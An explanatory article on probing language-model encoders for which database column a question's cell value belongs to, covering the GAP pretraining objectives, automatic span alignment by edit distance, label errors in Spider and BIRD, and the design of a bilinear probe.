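# Probing language model encoders for which column a cell value belongs to, and what the accuracy shows

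## The question the probe asks, and the models it was built for

Column-value matching tests what a language model's internal vectors record about a database. A question mentions a value, such as "Africa", without naming the column that holds it, Continent. The test is whether a small classifier can identify that column from the model's vectors alone. Shi, Ng and colleagues designed it in *Learning Contextual Representations for Semantic Parsing with Generation-Augmented Pre-Training* (2020) to study text-to-SQL models, which translate questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard database language.

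### A value without its column

Shi and colleagues started from the mistakes of an existing parser, the usual name for a program that does this translation. One question asked for "the average life expectancy for countries in Africa which are republics". The parser wrote:

```
SELECT Avg(LifeExpectancy) FROM country WHERE Continent = 'Africa'
```

This query runs without an error and returns a believable number, but it lacks the condition GovernmentForm = 'Republic', so the number is the average over every African country.

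A database's schema consists of its tables and column names, without the contents. A cell value is an entry in a table. The question above contains two cell values, "Africa" and "republics", but doesn't name the column for either. Schema linking means deciding which words of a question refer to which tables and columns. The parser linked "Africa" to the Continent column but failed to link "republics" to any column.

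The parser was RAT-SQL, running on top of the language model BERT. *RAT-SQL* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes links based on column names from links based on values. If a question repeats all or part of a column name, the shared words reveal the link, but if it mentions only a value, the paper says the link "requires background knowledge". A database search partly solves this problem. When a word in the question also occurs as an entry in a column, or as a whole word inside an entry, the parser receives a mark linking the word to that column. This search finds "Africa", but it misses "republics" in a column whose entries read "Republic" unless an earlier step strips the plural. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to missing domain knowledge, namely that a republic is a form of government.

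The example comes from *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 10,181 questions over 200 databases, which average 27.6 columns each. The training and test databases are different, so a parser cannot simply memorise which column holds which values. Yu and colleagues spelled out abbreviated column names ("stu_id" became "student id"), which helps a language model. They also left out questions that need common-sense knowledge from outside the database. They kept the republics question, presumably because anyone who opens the table can see the entries. A model that receives only the column names does not see those entries.

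### What the encoder computes, and what a probe adds

An encoder is the part of a language model that turns each input token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Shi and colleagues give it a single sequence made up of a start marker, the question, and the column names, with a column marker before each name. The only cell values in the sequence are those that appear in the question.

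The encoder is a transformer with 12 layers. In each layer, several attention heads update every token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. For token *i*, one head computes

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_V,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector of token *j*, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold weights learned in training, and $d$ is the length of the projected vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that token *j* has in the update of token *i*. Since *j* runs over the whole sequence, the vector for "republics" can take in something from GovernmentForm, and the other way round. Whether training has left the matrices with values that bring this particular pair together is an empirical matter, and it is what the probe is for.

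Training a parser normally updates the encoder along with the component that writes the SQL. For a probe, the researcher freezes the encoder's weights and uses it only to turn text into vectors. The probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors to predict a chosen property. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model *f* produces vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer *l* for an input *x*, and a probe *g* maps them to a property *z*. Here *x* is the question with its column names, *z* is the column to which a cell value belongs, and *g* compares the value's vector with the vector of each column. Belinkov traces the method to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Then as now, researchers used probes because the vectors are opaque and performance on a large task gives only a coarse idea of what they contain.

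### BART and the GAP encoders

The baseline encoder comes from BART, which Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019, *BART*) trained to restore damaged text. For the large version, they hid 30% of the tokens in each document by replacing runs of words with single blanks, and they shuffled the sentences. The training data was 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. BART has a 12-layer encoder, in which every token can draw on the text to both sides of it, and a 12-layer decoder, which writes the original text from left to right. Shi and colleagues used only the encoder for their parsers and for the probe.

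They then trained BART further on questions paired with tables, a method they called Generation-Augmented Pre-training (GAP). Such pairs are scarce, so they generated them. They took 500,000 tables from English Wikipedia, sampled two to six columns and some cell values at a time, and had another copy of BART, fine-tuned on Spider, write a question using them. Four questions per table gave two million pairs. In their example, the generator receives the columns Film, Result (with the value "Nominated") and Year (with an instruction to take the minimum), and it writes a question about the earliest year in which a film was nominated at the Oscars, although the input doesn't mention the Oscars.

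The generator learned its style from Spider, which also supplies the probe's questions. A GAP encoder may therefore beat BART on the probe partly because it was pretrained on similar questions.

GAP combines four training objectives. One of them, masked language modelling, hides 35% of the tokens in the joint sequence of question and column names, and the model has to restore them. The model can sometimes recover a hidden column name from the question, so this training encourages it to link the two without labelled links. An experiment with a second parser, IRNet, supports this. On Spider's development questions, the parser scored 0.680 with BART's encoder and 0.697 with the version trained on masking. When Shi and colleagues left the questions out of that training, the score fell to 0.678. It was 0.679 when they left out the column names, and also when they replaced the generated questions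 with the prose that surrounds a table on its web page. In *TaBert*, Yin, Neubig and colleagues had trained an earlier encoder on such prose and 26 million tables.

In Column Prediction, the model predicts, for each column in the input, whether the question uses it. The model averages the vectors of the column name's tokens and passes the result through a two-layer classifier. No manual labeling is needed, because the columns given to the generator count as used. This assumes that the generator worked all of them into the question. For a table of countries, GovernmentForm would be labeled "used" for a question about African republics even though the column name never occurs in the question, so the objective encourages the model to link the value to its column.

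Column Recovery replaces a column name with one of the column's cell values, and the decoder has to restore the name. In Shi and colleagues' example, the column "job" appears in the input as "manager", and the decoder must write "job". Column Recovery always replaces the name of a column that the question uses, and the question may then offer a clue. It replaces the names of other columns half the time, and the decoder must then recover the name from the value alone. The task resembles the republics problem in that the input is a value and the output is a column name, but here the value is in the column's own slot in the schema part of the sequence, whereas "republics" is in the question.

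The remaining objective, SQL generation, uses a separate set of 30,000 queries from GitHub, again with machine-written questions. The decoder produces the query from the question and the columns. This objective is mainly meant to teach the model to compose complicated queries.

Shi and colleagues probed four encoders: BART's and those of three versions of GAP, trained with masking alone, masking and Column Recovery, and masking and Column Prediction.

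All of these models have been superseded as text-to-SQL systems. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes the field's move from parsers like RAT-SQL to large language models, which developers prompt, fine-tune, train by reinforcement learning or run as agents. The best published test score it reports on BIRD, a benchmark built on 95 real databases, is 81.67%. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that can query the database before it answers, and it got 95.6% to 97.4% of questions right on databases published after its training cutoff. Such an agent can look up where "Republic" occurs.

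Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that most of the underlying models are now decoder-only. These models therefore lack the separate encoder that Shi and colleagues froze. The linking problem remains, however. Many recent systems treat schema linking as a separate subtask, according to *CHS-SQL* (2026), and Dave and colleagues still count grounding values among the persistent difficulties.

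### Decodable and used

Shi and colleagues already had evidence that GAP makes for better parsers. In RAT-SQL, exchanging BART's encoder for the GAP encoder raised accuracy on Spider's hidden test set from 0.651 to 0.697. They also took 40 development questions that the parser had got wrong with BART's encoder and counted the errors again with GAP:

| Type of error | With BART's encoder | With the GAP encoder |
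|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong choice of columns | 14 | 5 |
| Failing to infer a column from a value | 10 | 6 |
| Composing the query wrongly | 16 | 7 |

The count overstates GAP's advantage because the older parser had failed all 40 questions, and any parser that errs on different questions would look better on them. GAP improved least at inferring a column from a value, which was the republics error. The figures also describe whole parsers, in which the encoder and decoder learned together, so they don't show whether the encoder's vectors now link values to columns or the gain came from somewhere else. Freezing the encoder and probing it tests the vectors separately.

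A successful probe shows that the alignment between values and columns is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier of a stated kind can recover the right column from the frozen vectors. Showing that the model *uses* the alignment, meaning that its output depends on it, requires further evidence, because vectors can carry information that no later computation accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

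In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a clear but incomplete separation between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection. The separation is incomplete because further interventions indicated that the decodable directions help compute where the attention goes.

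Results vary among larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes can often identify a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B's representations, but the directions involved only weakly control which words the model predicts. In two Llama models, probe accuracy and control over predictions are both fairly high.

For the republics question, decodability would mean that a probe picks GovernmentForm from the encoder's vectors. Use would mean that a parser writes the condition GovernmentForm = 'Republic' because of what those vectors contain. The parser that dropped the condition may have had vectors that identified the column but a decoder that did not use them, and a parser that gets the condition right may have found the column another way. It is also unclear which model should be tested for use, because the frozen encoder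 writes no SQL, and further training changes its weights once it is part of a parser.

Shi and colleagues combine the two claims when they conclude that "the models capture more alignment signals, contributing to better semantic parser performance". Their own parser results don't fit the second half of that sentence well. The probe ranks Column Prediction above Column Recovery, but with IRNet, masking plus Column Recovery scored 0.711 and masking plus Column Prediction scored 0.704. With SQL generation added to both, the scores were 0.728 and 0.716. These differences are small, but they are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the alignment that the probe measures were what improved the parser.

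## Making the labels: aligning values in the SQL with words in the question

Training and testing the probe requires examples that pair a value in a question with the column it belongs to. Spider supplies most of this information through the gold SQL, the query its annotators wrote as the correct answer to each question. A condition such as GovernmentForm = 'Republic' gives both the value and its column. Spider doesn't record which words of the question express the value, and the probe needs those words because it averages the vectors of their tokens. Span alignment is the task of finding the span, or run of consecutive tokens, in the question that expresses a value in the gold SQL.

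Shi and colleagues considered hand annotation too costly and aligned the values automatically.

### Matching by edit distance

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a value from the gold SQL and count its tokens, *n*.
2. List every n-gram of the question, meaning every run of *n* consecutive tokens.
3. Score each n-gram against the value by fuzzy string matching, on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. Keep the best n-gram if it scores above 60. Otherwise leave the value out of the experiment.

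For integers they also use a dictionary of English number words, so that 3 in the SQL can match "three" in the question.

The score is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For strings *a* and *b*, let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first *i* characters of *a* and the first *j* characters of *b*. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

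$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c\cdot[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they are the same. The classic distance sets $c=1$. The usual 0–100 ratio sets $c=2$, so that a substitution costs as much as a deletion plus an insertion, and then divides by the combined length:

$$\text{score}(a,b)=100\left(1-\frac{D(|a|,|b|)}{|a|+|b|}\right)=\frac{200\,m}{|a|+|b|}$$

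Here *m* is the largest number of characters the two strings share in the same order. Shi and colleagues link to fuzzywuzzy, a Python library with several scorers, but don't name the one they used. The scores calculated below assume the plain ratio on lower-cased text, rounded to a whole number.

"Republic" is a single token, so the procedure compares it with each of the twelve words in "Give the average life expectancy for countries in Africa which are republics". Turning "republic" into "republics" takes one insertion, and the two words have 17 letters in total, so the similarity score is 100 × (1 − 1/17) = 94. The procedure correctly picks "republics", since the next-highest score is 43, for "Africa", which shares the letters r, i and c with "republic".

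### Wrong spans and missing values

The procedure can match short codes to the wrong word. Suppose a database stores sex as "F" or "M" and the question includes "the number of female students". The value "F" shares one letter with "female", and their combined length is 7, so the score is 200/7 ≈ 29. "F" also shares one letter with "of", but their combined length is only 3, so the score is 67 and the procedure keeps "of".

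A one-letter value scores 200/(*L* + 1) against a word of *L* letters that contains it: 67 for two letters and 50 for three. It can therefore match only itself or a two-letter word, and in English questions those are mostly words like "of", "in" and "me". For the value "M", the question "the number of male students" yields no match, since "male" scores 40. If the user instead writes "Show me the number of male students", the procedure keeps "me".

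In these cases the column label is still correct, because it comes from the SQL, but the probe receives the vector of the wrong word. It may still predict the right column, because attention lets the vector for "of" take in information from "female" next to it. A probe trained on such examples could therefore learn to predict columns from function words. A rule that no span may consist only of function words would leave these values unaligned, whereas a lookup table for common codes would align them correctly. *Comparison and Analysis of Value Linking in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koukouvinis, Katsogiannis-Meimarakis and Koutrika, 2026) reports that the parser ValueNet already handles gender abbreviations and location codes this way.

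Longer words can also produce false matches. "Male" and "female" score 80, and "Austria" and "Australia" score 88, while "Asia" and "Africa" score exactly 60 and just miss the threshold. The stored word scores 100 if it appears in the question, so a similar-looking word can be matched instead only when the question expresses the value differently.

Omissions also distort the results. If the question asks for "countries in Africa that have a king" and the SQL contains GovernmentForm = 'Monarchy', the best match for "monarchy" is "Africa", with a score of 43, so the value is left out. A parser most needs a good encoder for values like this, because a database search can find the column when the question repeats the stored word. The probe's accuracy therefore mainly reflects values that a parser could have looked up.

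Dropping a value also makes the question easier for the probe to get right. Shi and colleagues report instance-level accuracy, the share of questions in which the probe matches every cell value to its correct column. With "Monarchy" dropped, the question about kings counts as correct if the probe matches "Africa" to its column.

This filter removes little from Spider. Koukouvinis and colleagues found a text value in the SQL of only 21% of Spider's development and test examples. In those cases, the question contained the exact stored wording 99% of the time in the development set and 97% in the test set. This is mostly because Spider's annotators reused words from the tables when they wrote the questions. A difference of even one letter, as with "republics", is unusual.

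BIRD, the benchmark built on real databases, is harder to align. In its development set, 87% of questions need a value, and 72% of these contain it word for word. Of those that don't, 40% involve columns with fewer than five distinct values, which often hold codes, and 20% involve dates in another format. The same aligner will therefore lose or mislabel many more values on BIRD than on Spider.

### Eighteen ways to reword a value

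To test systems on such cases, Koukouvinis and colleagues built a benchmark, VLD-Bench, based on 18 kinds of mismatch between a question and a database entry, grouped into typing errors, formatting, structure (such as word order) and meaning. The researchers had a language model reword stored values, rejected 82% of the rewordings they checked by hand, and inserted the others into existing questions while keeping the stored form in the SQL. This gave 2,020 questions, 1,811 of them from BIRD.

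ValueNet is the closest system in their comparison to Shi and colleagues' aligner. It uses Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one edit. The table shows the plain ratio for some of the benchmark's examples beside ValueNet's relative loss of recall for the whole category. Recall here is the share of questions for which the system finds every entry it needs.

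| Stored value | Wording in the question | Score of the closest words | ValueNet's loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | Tumbelweed | 90 | 2% |
| Durability | durabilities | 82 | 10% |
| Autobiographer | Auto biographer | 83 ("biographer") | 70% |
| Disciplined | not undisciplined | 92 ("undisciplined") | 69% |
| Port Chelsea | Chelsea Port | 58 | 96% |
| Advertisement | Ad | 27 | 84% |
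| female | woman | 36 | 100% |

Edit distance works well for typing errors and plurals but fails on abbreviations and synonyms because it compares letters. In the rows in between, a wrong span can still get a high score. The value "Disciplined" has one token, so the aligner can return only one word, and it keeps "undisciplined" without the "not". For the value "Port Chelsea", in a question about schools "in Chelsea Port", the span "Chelsea Port" scores just below the threshold, but "in Chelsea" scores 73, so the aligner keeps that instead.

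ValueNet has a harder task than an aligner because it starts from the question and has to find the right entry in the whole database, whereas an aligner already knows the value and only has to pick among the words of one question. ValueNet's losses therefore show which kinds of rewording are hard for edit distance, but an aligner should lose less. One can also measure an aligner's losses directly on the benchmark, since its makers substituted the reworded values and the correct spans are recoverable. The benchmark can't show how common each kind of rewording is among real users, because a language model supplied the candidates and the makers set out to fill every category.

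Whole systems also do poorly on these questions. CSC-SQL, whose search for values relies on shared words, answered 77% of the original Spider questions and 64% of the BIRD questions correctly, but only 13% of the reworded ones. GPT-5.2, which received the schema but no search tool, fell from 66% on BIRD to 25% on the reworded questions. When given the correct entries, the systems recovered to about their original accuracy, so the wording of the values had caused the drop. A probe whose labels leave out such values provides little evidence about the cases in which current systems most need improvement.

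Comparing meanings instead of letters recovers some synonyms. OpenSearch-SQL, which compares vectors of the phrase and the entry, loses 48% of its recall on synonyms, while ValueNet loses all of it. An aligner could also compare vectors, but they shouldn't come from the encoder being probed. Otherwise the aligner would tend to keep the values that this encoder already represents well, which would inflate the probe's accuracy.

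### Which column counts as correct

Each label pairs a span in the question with a column. The gold SQL specifies one column, but sometimes another would also be reasonable.

Sometimes one phrase belongs to two columns. A question about flights that leave from or arrive at a certain airport may mention the airport's code once, but the SQL uses it in two conditions, one on the departure column and one on the arrival column. The aligner then produces two examples with the same span and different labels, and a probe that picks one column per span must get one of them wrong. A fair evaluation would accept either column or leave the question out. One value can also match two spans. If the same word occurs twice in the question, both occurrences score 100 and the aligner needs a rule for choosing between them. Shi and colleagues don't describe how they treated either case.

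Other values occur in several columns of the database, although the question refers to only one. One example in Spider is a question about "United Airlines flights arriving in ASY Airport". Airport codes can appear in both the departure and the arrival column, and only the word "arriving" shows which one the user means. The gold SQL is a better source of labels here than a search for the string "ASY", because it names DestAirport. The example is also a good test of the encoder, since the parser produced Airline = 'ASY' with BART's encoder and selected DestAirport with the GAP encoder.

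When two tables have columns with the same name, even the context may not show which column a value belongs to. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, discuss a BIRD question about a "doctor's diagnosis" in a database where both the Examination and Patient tables have a Diagnosis column. Neither the question nor its accompanying notes indicate which one to use. The encoder input that Shi and colleagues describe lists column names without their tables, so the two columns would differ only in their position in the list and the names around them. A probe that picked the column not used in the label would be marked wrong even if it had correctly recognized the value as a diagnosis.

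Numbers raise a different problem, because many numbers in a query aren't cell values. In "sales greater than 123", the number is a threshold, and there may be no product that sold exactly 123 units. Koukouvinis and colleagues exclude numbers and dates for this reason, while Shi and colleagues include at least the integers. In the sales example, the word "sales" identifies the column, while "123" could belong to any numerical column. In a query that asks for groups with more than two rows, the 2 restricts a count and belongs to no column. Text values and numbers test different abilities, so it makes sense to report them separately.

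### Errors in the gold SQL

The gold SQL itself is often wrong. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimate that 27% of Spider's development set and 37% of BIRD's contain annotation errors. Their system has several language models write their own queries, compares these with the gold SQL, and learns which model to trust for which kind of query. On 298 BIRD tasks that people had checked, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92. The Spider estimate uses the same method without such a check, but a separate manual review also found many flaws. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GBV-SQL*, had three graduate students inspect Spider's development set. The students found 183 flawed items among those the paper's own system had failed and 62 among those it had passed, together about 24% of the 1,034 questions.

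Audits of BIRD report error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they count different things. Annotation errors affect the probe only when the SQL pairs a value with the wrong column. Most errors, such as a missing DISTINCT or an extra output column, leave the pairing intact. *SQLoom* (2026) lists the most frequent problems in an audit of Spider: 163 cases in which the evaluation rejected a correct prediction, 108 in which the gold query returned too many or too few columns for a vaguely worded question, and 31 in which the gold query's logic contradicted the question. The last kind is the most likely to pair a value with the wrong column.

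The share of BIRD queries judged faulty depends on how strictly the auditors read the questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a corrected 500-question subset in which the SQL was changed in 16.1% of cases and ambiguous questions were left as they were. Jin and Zhu, who also rewrote questions, changed the SQL in 41 of 100. One recurring error they found could affect column labels. In a database of forum posts, one table records who owns a post and another records who edited it, but the gold SQL for six questions about a user's own posts uses the table of edits.

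Two automatic checks catch some of the bad labels. The first is to run the gold SQL and inspect every query that returns nothing. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) found 25 such queries in Spider's test set, and 21 of them were wrong, mostly because they compared values incorrectly or mishandled missing entries. The second is to look up each value in the column that the SQL assigns to it, ignoring leading and trailing spaces. Chen and colleagues found stray spaces in the text columns of Spider's flight_2 database that make many correct-looking queries return the wrong answer. The column labels from those queries are still correct.

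### Labels by hand and labels from tables

Instead of using string matching, people can mark the spans by hand. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* for the SQUALL dataset of 11,276 questions about Wikipedia tables. Two experts wrote a SQL query for each question and linked its parts to the words that express them. For "How many cities have at least 25,000 people?", they linked "how many" to the counting function and "people" to the population column. In a pilot, they agreed on 75.1% of the alignments at first and on 93.3% after discussion. These figures cover every part of the query, including the values, which are probably among the easier parts to align.

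An alignment took 15 seconds on average, compared with 34 for writing the query. At that speed, one person could align Spider's development set in a little over four hours and all 10,181 questions in about 42. Spider's queries are more complex, so aligning them would take longer, but marking only the values would reduce the time. A research team could easily label at least the test questions by hand.

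Some of these labels already exist. Lei and colleagues labelled Spider by hand in 2020. For *An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance* (2021), two software engineers annotated the links between questions and schemas in Spider's development set. More recently, *SQLoom* introduced Spider-Refined, a corrected training set with verified alignments.

Hand labelling doesn't remove the selection effect by itself. SQUALL excludes questions whose values couldn't be reconstructed from the marked words by fuzzy matching, because its parser had to copy values from the question. This left 11,276 of 11,468 questions, a loss of under 2%. A probe doesn't need to copy values, so its labels can keep matches that fuzzy matching would miss, such as "king" for "Monarchy".

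Labels can be made with less effort from text that describes a table. In *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) pretrained an encoder called STRUG on ToTTo, a collection of about 120,000 sentences with the Wikipedia tables they describe. If a phrase in the sentence matches a cell's contents, their rule assigns the phrase to that cell's column. For example, given "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships" and a table of the athlete's results, the rule links "1995" to Year and "World Championships" to Competition. This is weak supervision, meaning that a rule produces the labels and nobody confirms each one. The method uses no SQL, so errors in gold queries can't affect the labels, but the rule requires an exact match and therefore misses every reworded value.

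Deng and colleagues compared two versions of these labels. For the first, they used cleaned-up sentences and considered only the cells that ToTTo's annotators had marked as relevant. For the second, they searched the raw sentence for any cell in the table. The two versions gave similar results. Without access to database contents, RAT-SQL answered 73.3% of Spider's development questions correctly using the encoder trained on the first version and 74.2% using the encoder trained on the second, compared with 69.8% using BERT.

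A probe still needs human checks on its labels, even though pretraining can do without them. In pretraining, occasional wrong labels have little effect among many thousands of correct ones, and the researchers measure success on a separate task. They score a probe against the labels in its test set, so a correct prediction counts as an error wherever the label is wrong. It is therefore sensible to train the probe on automatic labels and test it on labels that a person has checked.

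### Auditing the aligner

If hand-checking the whole test set is impractical, checking a sample will still show how good the labels are. *Coverage* is the share of cell values in the gold SQL for which the aligner returns a span. *Precision* is the share of returned examples in which both the span and the column are right. A higher threshold raises precision by removing doubtful matches, but lowers coverage because it also removes some correct ones. A checked sample makes it possible to choose the threshold based on evidence instead of adopting 60.

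Measuring precision requires someone to read the examples. If 190 of 200 randomly chosen examples are correct, the estimate is 95%, with a margin of about three percentage points. The checker should count wrong spans and wrong columns separately, because the two errors have different effects. The checker should also read a sample of the values that the aligner dropped, because the meaning of 90% coverage depends on whether the missing values are mostly row counts or mostly synonyms.

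Label errors weigh more heavily on instance-level accuracy than on accuracy per value. Suppose that a share *e* of the column labels is wrong, that the errors are independent, and that a perfect probe always predicts the true column. It scores a point for a question with *k* values only if all *k* labels are right, so its expected accuracy is

$$(1-e)^k$$

With 5% of labels wrong, the ceiling is 95% for questions with one value, 90% for two and 86% for three. With 10% wrong, it is 90%, 81% and 73%. For a whole test set, the ceiling is the average of these figures, weighted by how many questions have one value, two values and so on.

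Real errors aren't quite independent. A bad gold query can make every label in its question wrong, and this clustering raises the ceiling for a given *e*, to at most 1 − *e*. The formula also fits wrong spans less well than wrong columns, since a probe given the vector for "of" may still predict the right column.

The formula still helps in judging published results. The best encoder in Shi and colleagues' experiment reached 44.51%. For wrong column labels alone to reduce a perfect probe's score to that level, a third of them would have to be wrong if every question had two values, and more than half if every question had one. Nothing in the audits of Spider suggests column errors on that scale, so most of the shortfall must come from the wrong spans, the probe or the encoders. Label errors also narrow the measured gaps between encoders. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and each question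 has two values, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as about 8.

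## Building and training the probe

For each labelled value, the probe uses the encoder's vectors to compute a probability for every column of the database.

### From tokens to probabilities

From the sequence of the question and the column names, the frozen encoder computes a vector of *d* numbers for every token. In the large version of BART, *d* is 1,024. The probe of Shi and colleagues then works in four steps:

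1. Average the vectors of the tokens in the value's span. Call the result $x_i$ for value *i*.
2. Average the vectors of the tokens in each column name. Call the result $y_j$ for column *j*.
3. Multiply both by learned matrices with *k* rows, which gives the shorter vectors $v_i=W_v x_i$ and $c_j=W_c y_j$. The number *k* is the projection size.
4. Take the dot product of $v_i$ with every $c_j$ and turn these scores into probabilities:

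$$p(c_j\mid v_i)=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot c_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(v_i\cdot c_l)}$$

The sum is over all columns in the input. Combining a span's vectors into one, as in the first two steps, is called pooling.

Training adjusts $W_v$ and $W_c$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(c^*\mid v_i)$, where $c^*$ is the correct column. The loss is near 0 when the probe gives the correct column a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

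The probe compares two vectors instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the same two matrices work for any database, whatever its columns. An ordinary classifier has one output for each label and could never predict a column that was missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the same design to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically, where the number of candidates varies with the length of the sentence.

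### One prediction by hand

Suppose that the encoder's vectors have only two numbers, and that it splits "republics" into "republic", with the vector (2, 1), and "s", with the vector (0, 1). Their average is (1, 1). Let $W_v$ keep the first number and double the second, so that *v* = (1, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, let $W_c$ leave the column vectors unchanged. If "government" has the vector (1, 1) and "form" has (0, 1), then GovernmentForm gets their average, (0.5, 1). With made-up vectors for two other columns, the calculation is:

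| Column | Vector *c* | Score *v* · *c* | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.171 |
| GovernmentForm | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.766 |
| LifeExpectancy | (−1, 0.5) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

The exponentials add up to 15.90, and dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities. The probe correctly predicts GovernmentForm, with a loss of −ln 0.766 = 0.27. A probe that gave all three columns the same probability would have a loss of ln 3 = 1.10.

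Training continues even though the answer is already right. The derivative of the loss with respect to a column's score is the column's probability, minus 1 if the column is correct. In this example, the derivatives are 0.171 for Continent, −0.234 for GovernmentForm and 0.063 for LifeExpectancy. The next step therefore raises the score of GovernmentForm and lowers the other two, Continent more than LifeExpectancy because its probability was higher.

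### What kind of function the probe is

Substituting the two projections into the dot product gives

$$v_i\cdot c_j=(W_v x_i)^\top(W_c y_j)=x_i^\top A\,y_j,\qquad A=W_v^\top W_c$$

The score is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in the value vector when the column vector is held fixed, and vice versa. The matrix *A* is *d* × *d*, but its rank is at most *k* because both projections output only *k* numbers, so the probe can compare a value with a column along at most *k* pairs of directions.

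When *k* = 1, the probe reduces each value and each column to a single number and scores each pair by multiplying the two. If the value's number is positive, the probe always selects the column with the largest number, and if it is negative, the column with the smallest. It therefore can't select any other column in that input. Larger projections remove this restriction but add weights. With *d* = 1,024 and *k* = 256, the two matrices together have 524,288 weights, many more than Spider has questions.

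Shi and colleagues don't specify whether values and columns share one matrix in their "linear transformation". If they share one, *A* is symmetric, and the probe can only stretch or drop directions that the two kinds of vector have in common. Two separate matrices seem safer because a value and a column name play different roles in the sequence, and separate matrices can also match a direction in the value vectors with a different direction in the column vectors.

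Leaving out the learned matrices works badly. In *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) linked words to columns by the plain dot product of their BERT vectors, without any training. On a hand-labelled version of Spider, this reached a column F1 of 10.8, compared with 65.1 for fuzzy string matching. Their own method, ETA, reached 82.5 with a score of the same bilinear form, but it also fine-tunes the encoder, so the difference doesn't show how much the learned matrices alone contribute. The plain dot product's low score is also weak evidence that BERT's vectors lack the alignment, which may lie in directions that the dot product does not match up.

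### Linear, bilinear or multilayer

The simplest probe, a linear function of the two concatenated vectors, can't work with a softmax over columns. Its score would be $a\cdot x_i+b\cdot y_j$, and the first term cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every column, so the probe would rank a question's columns in the same order for every value.

The probe therefore needs some interaction between the two vectors. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) gave their linear probe both vectors and their element-by-element product in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, one of the works that Shi and colleagues say they follow. This amounts to a bilinear score in which *A* has entries only on its diagonal, plus a term that depends on the candidate alone. A full bilinear probe can also relate numbers at different positions, such as the third number of one vector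 and the seventieth of the other.

A multilayer probe passes the pair through one or more hidden layers and can learn relations that a bilinear probe cannot. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical task, which most resembles column-value matching, a bilinear probe reached 89.0% accuracy, a probe with one hidden layer 92.3%, and one with two 93.9%. Multilayer probes also memorise more easily, so part of the gain may come from the probe itself. Adding a hidden layer does not always produce a gain. In *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues used probes to detect swapped words from BERT's vectors, and even 16,384 test sentences were too few to distinguish a linear probe from one with a hidden layer of 20 units.

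Another advantage of the bilinear probe is its similarity to an attention head, which also multiplies two vectors by learned matrices and takes the dot product. The probe therefore tests for an alignment that a single head in a parser could pick up. It makes sense to report the bilinear probe as the main result and run a multilayer probe as a check. If both score low, the encoder's vectors probably contain little of the alignment. If only the multilayer probe scores well, the encoding may be more complicated or the probe may be memorising, and further tests are needed to tell which.

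A softmax output layer gives the columns probabilities that sum to 1, which suits values with a single correct column. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, instead scored each label separately, with a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to columns, this would let a probe accept both the departure and the arrival column for an airport code that the SQL uses twice. The probe could also accept no column, so the researcher would have to choose a threshold.

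### Published settings and missing ones

Shi and colleagues trained their probes with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, at a learning rate of 0.00001 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each batch contained 96 examples. The paper does not state several other settings that someone repeating the experiment would need:

- The projection size, which limits the rank of *A*.
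- The encoder layer. It was presumably the last, whose output the parser receives.
- The split between training and test questions. Spider's test set was hidden at the time, so they probably trained on the training questions and tested on the development questions.
- The number of examples left after alignment, and whether an example is a question or a single value.
- The random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the batches, and the number of runs behind each accuracy.

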